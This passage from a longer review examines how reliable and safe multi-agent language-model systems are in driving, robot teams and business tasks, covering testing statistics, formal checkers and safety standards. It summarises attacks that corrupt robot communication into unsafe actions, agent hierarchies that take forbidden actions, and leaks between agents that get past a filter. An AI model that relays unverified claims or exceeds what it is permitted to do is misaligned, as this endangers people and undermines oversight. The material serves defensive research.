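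In CoLMDriver, a fast controller steers and brakes continuously while language models negotiate in parallel and send it their decisions as they become available. Accounting for the models' delay lowered the driving score by only 6.6% in the merging scenarios. This design works for deciding which car goes first, because the negotiation can start well before the cars meet. It wouldn't help if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van while the models were still negotiating.

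### Keeping messages away from the steering

A car can also keep shared information out of its path planner and use it only to check the planner's proposals. In *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026), the planner uses only the car's own cameras and proposes many possible paths and speeds. Roadside units and other cars send the positions of objects they have detected, and a separate model predicts where those objects will go. Software then calculates the probability that each proposed path is free of collisions. If the planner's top-ranked path is safe enough, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the closest alternative that is safe enough.

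On 85 simulated routes, the planner alone had a driving score of 57.6. Adding the safety check with only the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding detections from roadside units raised it to 70.7. Li and colleagues then hid all pedestrians from the car's own sensors in 72 scenarios. The number of scenarios with a collision rose from 17 to 19, compared with a rise from 19 to 32 for an earlier system that feeds shared data directly into its planner.

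A planner may not learn to use messages if few of its training examples require them. In the training data for these simulations, the car could itself see the cause in 97.7% of the cases where the expert driver braked, so the planner had almost no examples in which a message should have changed its decision.

CoSel doesn't use language, and it couldn't act on a report that a cyclist looks unsteady. But a wrong message can do only limited harm because the car always follows one of its own planner's proposals, though an invented obstacle could still make it stop unnecessarily. Engineers can also trace every change of path to the detection that caused it.

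### Robot teams

Robots that share a warehouse or a patrol route usually have more time to talk than cars. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) examined what happens when an attacker corrupts robots' communication. The study tested three language models on five team tasks, including keeping to a patrol zone, handling cargo and approving handoffs.

In each team, the robots either talked directly to each other, discussed a plan proposed by a central planner, or reported back to a central planner that stayed in charge and revised the plan based on their reports. Corrupted information led to unsafe actions in all three setups, so adding a central planner didn't solve the problem.

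A robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept the same claim when a teammate passes it on as a status report. Agents similarly lose the source of a claim when they store it in long-term memory. Huang and colleagues address this with software that records where each claim came from and looks for supporting evidence before another robot can use it. This reduced violations from 70.0% to 36.6% of attempts.

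Robot teams can also fail without an attacker, especially on jobs that never end. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) studies robot teams directed by a single language model on missions such as disaster response, where fires spread and people move. The model's context keeps growing, and its reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets grows. Once the robots have searched the whole area, the model ends the search even though the situation is still changing.

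Mendoza and colleagues had the model hand routine work to conventional coordination software, which directed some of the robots without further instructions. They also showed the model how old each observation was. This addresses a weakness of prose reports, since "the east stairwell is clear" reads the same an hour after the robot sent it.

### Tests outside simulation

The cars described here that communicate in natural language drove only in simulators, and Gao and colleagues list tests with real vehicles as future work for SafeCoop. A June 2026 survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)*, also finds that most of the evidence on cars that share what their neural networks have learned about a scene comes from simulations and benchmarks, and it considers real-world deployment unresolved. Tests with robots have gone a little further. RoCo, a 2023 system in which robot arms plan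 through dialogue, included a physical test where a person and a robot arm worked together by talking.

In *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sarlak, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3 text summaries of what several vehicles had detected and asked it to choose an action. The summaries came partly from recordings made by real cars. The model worked through the recordings afterwards and didn't control a vehicle.

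*CoVLM-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,196 pairs of images taken at the same moment by a car and a roadside camera. In 98.3% of the pairs, the roadside labels included at least one object missing from the car's labels, so real cars could learn a lot from other viewpoints. But eight vision-language models with no extra training each answered between 16.9% and 51.1% of the questions about these scenes correctly, even though they saw both images and no car had to describe its view in words.

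Recordings of real traffic include the bad light and awkward angles that simulators tend to leave out. But they can't show whether a message would have prevented a crash, because the recorded road users don't react to the model's decisions.

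## Can consistent and safe behaviour be guaranteed?

Before letting a team of agents run a warehouse, a company might ask its supplier for a guarantee. The supplier could mean any of these claims by that word:

- An average: the team finished 97% of its test runs correctly.
- A statistical bound: if future runs resemble the tests, we can be 95% confident that the team will cause harm in fewer than one run in a thousand.
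- A proof: whatever the agents write to each other, no robot will enter a locked zone, as long as the sensors and brakes work as specified.

An average over past runs does not show which future runs will go wrong, or how badly. A bound on how often harm occurs still allows some harm. Only a proof can rule out a behaviour, and it applies only when its stated conditions hold.

### Why the same team acts differently

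A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can therefore differ from the first word. The output usually isn't repeatable even at a setting called temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if you add from left to right, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If you add the two small numbers first, you get 101. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

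Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference can change the rest of the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where no token is a clear favourite.

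Engineers can fix this by making the order of addition independent of the batch. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in a widely used serving program. Customers who rent a closed model can't install the fix themselves. Even with the fix, a change of hardware or software version can change the answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which switching only the serving software changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

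Perfectly repeatable arithmetic ensures only that an agent gives the same output for the same context, and in a team the context can vary. If two researcher agents work in parallel, their messages may arrive in a different order from one run to the next, so the writer agent reads a different text. Users also word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five paraphrases of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. Most models coped better with failing tools than with rewording. When a provider updates a model, every agent that runs on it may change at once.

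Many of these differences are harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each with six older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The order in which agents used their tools scored 0.87 for similarity across runs, where 1 means identical, and the inputs they gave those tools scored 0.69. Their final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

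Agents that used their tools in a consistent order were right in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Variation in the details they gave the tools had no detectable link with success, but these tools tolerated small differences. A search for "alice" works as well as one for "Alice", but paying $1,000 instead of $100 would do harm. Vague requests lowered the consistency of these details from 0.72 to 0.52, so a company can reduce some of the variation by writing clearer instructions.

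### Succeeding every time

If a team succeeds with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of $k$ runs with probability $p^k$. For a team that is right 90% of the time,

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

so it has less than an even chance of getting through eight runs without a failure.

On a benchmark with $T$ tasks, where $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, the usual measure is the average

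$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Two teams with the same 90% average can score very differently on this measure. A team that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 43% when all eight runs must succeed. A team that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 90% for any number of runs. The company could rely on the second team if it gave the tenth kind of task to someone else.

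Testers have only a limited number of runs from which to estimate the chance that $k$ runs all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, *WRIT* (2026) uses $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. For 18 successes in 20 runs and $k=8$, the estimate is 0.35. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 0.43, but that method overestimates on average, because an observed success rate that is too high raises the eighth power by more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

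The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 customer-service benchmark. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single try but succeeded on all eight tries only 25% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, and software checked the final state of the databases for missing, wrong or unwanted changes.

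| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 did nearly half the tasks dependably, and its success rate on the others averaged about 36%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. Qwen3.8-27B was much less predictable, although its single-attempt score was only 15 points lower. Many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes to a database, so a company that looked only for crashes or error messages would miss them.

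The gap can be much smaller. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when they had to succeed in all five runs rather than one, while gpt-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower. Succeeding five times in a row is easier than succeeding twenty times, but the result suggests that the best models are now quite consistent on some kinds of work.

Averages can hide the remaining variation. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran an agent pipeline three times on the same database tasks. The overall success rate was steady, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.2 points depending on the model, but the outcome changed between runs on 7% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 21–22% with DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

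### How much can testing show?

Suppose a team causes a particular harm with probability $p$ per run. It gets through $n$ independent runs without causing it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible after a test with no failures:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the test would have had a 95% or greater chance of producing at least one failure.

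Say the charger company tests its team on 3,000 past cases, and no notice clears an unsafe model. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in a thousand. If the company sends 20,000 notices a year, this result is still compatible with about 20 dangerous ones. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million cases without a failure. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company would need over 50% more cases to support the same bound.

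Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system is safe from the rarest hazards. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft.

The runs also have to be independent. The company could reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 cases a hundred times each, but this would be much weaker evidence. If the team always misreads test records with an unusual date format, and none of the 30 cases has one, repeating them won't reveal the problem. Thirty different cases without a failure show only that fewer than about 10% of cases make the team fail every time.

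A bound on the failure rate also applies only to the system and setting that were tested. A new model version, a reworded instruction or a different database may change the rate, and the old tests can't show by how much. In the MasDrift tests described earlier, hierarchies running entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol rarely took forbidden actions, but those in which Sol supervised a smaller model often did. Thousands of clean runs with the all-Sol hierarchies would have been little help in predicting how often the mixed ones failed.

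*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately, so that a high success rate can't offset rule-breaking. These steps make a test harder to manipulate but don't help to find rare failures.

Majority voting seems to offer a shortcut. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report 3.4 errors per million actions from up to 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, the majority would indeed be wrong only about once in a million decisions. But agents share blind spots, and the paper includes a formula for that case:

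$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

Here $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate with independent errors, $p$ is one agent's error rate, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The paper puts $\rho$ at about 0.08 for models from different families. At that value, the formula guarantees only an error rate below 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The paper also says that voting can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but by its own formula, guaranteeing 3.4 errors per million requires a correlation of at most about 0.00005. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would take almost 900,000 actions without an error.

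### Letting agents propose and a checker decide

A proof can avoid these problems by making no assumptions about the agents. The team only proposes actions, and separate software decides whether to carry them out.

Let $S$ be a set of safe states, and suppose the following hold:

1. The system starts in $S$.
2. The checker accepts a proposal only if every state that could result lies in $S$.
3. From every state in $S$, the system has a fallback, such as braking, that keeps it in $S$.

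The system then never leaves $S$, because at each step it either carries out an accepted proposal or uses the fallback. This argument holds even if the agents misunderstand each other, make different decisions from run to run or are hostile.

The checker has to be ordinary software with known behaviour. In the office tasks described earlier, telling an agent to check for authorization prevented nearly all forbidden actions. But a language model did that checking, so its success rate is also an average rather than a guarantee.

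*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh et al., 2025) describes a checker of this kind built for a single robot. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, distance readings and goal as text, then writes the next few movements. For each step, software calculates the reachable set, which contains every position the robot could be in given the limits on noise and measurement error.

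For example, a robot moving in a straight line might plan three steps of 0.5 metres. If each step can be off by up to 0.05 metres, the robot will end up between 1.35 and 1.65 metres from its start. With an obstacle at 1.6 metres, the checker rejects the plan, even though the robot would most likely stop at 1.5. Shortening the last step to 0.4 metres changes the range to 1.25–1.55 metres, which ends before the obstacle. The actual software makes such adjustments automatically. If it can't find a safe version in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

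The theorem assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, that noise stays within known limits, and that the robot can brake and then stay still. It also assumes enough earlier driving data to limit how sharply the robot's behaviour can change. In simulation, the robot never collided. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the plan's length. GPT-4o was slower than the checker, supplying a new plan at most about 1.5 times a second. Hafez and colleagues also ran the system on a small car in a laboratory where ten cameras tracked its position.

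In a team of robots, the assumption that obstacles don't move is false, because each robot is a moving obstacle for the others. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses coordination at a higher level, namely which robot does which job and when. The system it describes keeps an official record of tasks, robots, energy levels and reserved equipment. A language model or any other planner may propose a change, but software commits it only if it satisfies several rules, such as that earlier tasks are complete, the robot has enough energy, and no other robot has reserved the workstation. If no proposal passes, the system makes no new commitment.

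The proof assumes that the record never shows conditions as more favourable than they are. For example, a workstation listed as free must actually be free. Tang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks. The completion scores below include a penalty for rule violations.

| Method | Work completed | Invalid commitments | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 0 | 11.8 s |
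| DART-DAG planner | 55% | 200 | 0.03 s |
| LiP-LP planner | 55% | 133 | 0.02 s |
| Fixed task plan | 18% | 0 | 1.7 s |

The full system's zero is less impressive than it looks, because the checker enforces the same kinds of rules that the score counts. The more useful finding is that the robots still finished their work, although the delay grew quickly with the size of the job. With 20 robots on a simulated construction site, the full system completed 90% of the tasks and needed 316 seconds of computing time, compared with less than two for the simple planners. The simulation did not include faulty motors, sensor errors or dropped connections.

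Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, add rules about time. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols such as $\Box$ for "always" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually". The rule that robots must respond to every fire they observe becomes

$$\Box(\text{fire observed} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{fire put out})$$

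Software converts each set of rules into an automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. It then searches for task orders that the automaton accepts. A language model breaks each task into smaller steps, such as fetching water and spraying it, and an optimiser assigns those steps to robots.

In an 11-minute simulation of an accident at a chemical plant, 40 robots handled 41 tasks made up of 155 steps and met every ordering requirement. The system completed 96% of its tasks in a comparison where the best alternative completed 76%. It also completed every task in trials with eight real robots on a small model of an industrial site.

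The system depended heavily on human input. The operator made 140 inputs during the 11 minutes, about one every five seconds. Without human checking, the quality of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. The system also assumes perfect communication and robots that reliably carry out commands such as "acquire water". Chen and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic. Their guarantee therefore covers the order of the tasks, but not whether the robots succeed in putting out the fire.

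### What a proof leaves open

A robot protected by Hafez and colleagues' checker can still drive safely to the wrong room. The theorem covers only collisions, so every movement could pass the check even if the language model misread the destination. Similarly, if the charger company's planner asked for a notice about last year's chargers, a checker that compared each notice with the laboratory's database could approve it even though it was about the wrong chargers.

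The checker's information about the site can also be wrong. A distance sensor may miss a glass door, or a robot may fail to report that it is still using a workstation. The proof is then still mathematically valid, but it no longer describes the site. Such errors are more likely if the checker's record depends on free-text messages. When a robot writes that it is "basically done" with a workstation, the system has to interpret that as "free" or "reserved", and the proof does not cover whether that interpretation is correct.

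A safe system may also do nothing. A robot that brakes at the start and never moves satisfies the collision theorem. GPT-4o tended to propose a speed of zero until Hafez and colleagues set a minimum speed in its instructions. In Tang and colleagues' factory, the fixed task plan broke no rules but stalled after 18% of the work, because it couldn't include tasks that the robots discovered later.

Requiring a robot to act "eventually" doesn't solve this in practice, because a robot that hasn't put out a fire after three hours still hasn't broken the rule. A useful rule needs a deadline, and meeting it depends on the robot's speed, its battery and the fire, none of which the checker controls.

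Finally, the checker has to cover every route to the outside world. The privacy filter described earlier covered only final answers, so it did not prevent leaks in messages between agents.

### Why mathematics is different

Teams of agents have produced guaranteed results in mathematics in much the same way. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published two number theory papers totalling 261 pages. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, the work came from two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator.

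Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. The class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. The main paper proves one of their predictions, that the 5-torsion part of the class group has an average size of 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had already proved the corresponding result for 3-torsion in 1971.

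Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. The proofs passed without custom axioms, which could have been used to assume the theorems instead of proving them.

The agents could have misled each other and wasted hours, but a wrong claim in a message couldn't have ended up in the checked theorem, because the checker examines the finished proof, which is the product itself. Checking a robot's plan guarantees less, because the plan only predicts what will happen when motors turn and people walk past.

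Failed attempts also do no harm in mathematics. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4% of Li and colleagues' business tasks, but succeeded every time on only 10.9%. With a perfect checker and unlimited retries, the higher figure is the one that matters. But an agent that issues refunds can't try 20 times and keep the best result, because it will already have issued the other 19 refunds.

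A proof checker doesn't ensure that agents will find a valid proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The same problem arises when a robot is given the wrong destination, but mathematicians have time to examine a short statement before relying on it.

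### What safety standards ask for

Engineers set numerical limits on dangerous failures long before language models existed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. At the strictest level, SIL 4, an emergency shutdown that is rarely needed must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously when used. (Rabanser and colleagues quote 1 in 100,000, the lower end of the SIL 4 range.) A function that works continuously must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

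Those figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. A software fault is there from the start and appears whenever the right conditions arise. The standard therefore relies mainly on how engineers develop the software. They must write down the safety requirements, trace each one through the design to a test, control every change, and have the result independently assessed. The methods get stricter at higher levels. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

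Cars have their own safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and ranks them by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system misjudges a scene. A misunderstanding between two cars fits better under ISO 21448, because both radios and both models may be working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

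Some standards also require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on one. For a warehouse, the main claim might be that no robot will hit a person. More specific claims would support it, for example that the scanners detect people at five metres, that the robots can stop within two metres, and that no command reaches the motors without passing the checker. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test report or a proof, and the assumptions behind the argument must be listed. A proof like Hafez and colleagues' can support one of these claims but not the whole case.

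Coordination in free text is hard to fit into such an argument. A tester can list every permitted value of a fixed field, but not every sentence an agent might send or every way another agent might read it. A requirement is hard to trace when it reaches the agent that needs it only if a summary written during the run includes it. A failed test may pass on the next run because the server is less busy. If the supplier updates its model, the company has to work out which of its evidence still applies, often without knowing what changed.

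Reliability is also hard to guarantee through redundancy. Engineers often justify replacing one very reliable component with two cheaper ones by arguing that the two will fail independently. Two agents running on the same model can't be assumed to do so, and Patel and colleagues' formula shows that even a small correlation between failures can undo most of the benefit.

The usual solution is to keep the safety function separate from the agents. Engineers develop a small conventional component, such as a speed limiter or a zone lock, to the required standard and show that nothing the agents do can interfere with it. In the safety case, they then assume that any message between agents may be wrong. The agents can still plan the work in ordinary language, and their mistakes waste time and money but can't override the safety component.

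This works only when software can recognise the harm without understanding the text, as a zone lock does using a position and a map. In the charger team's case, the harm depends on how customers interpret the notice. "B has performed well in all tests so far" could persuade someone to use an unsafe charger, even though the sentence doesn't formally clear it. The company could let the agents fill in only a fixed list of models and statuses, check it against the laboratory's records, and print standard wording for each status. If it wants the agents to write freely, it has to rely on test statistics and a person who reads the notice before it goes out. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable when it acts alone.
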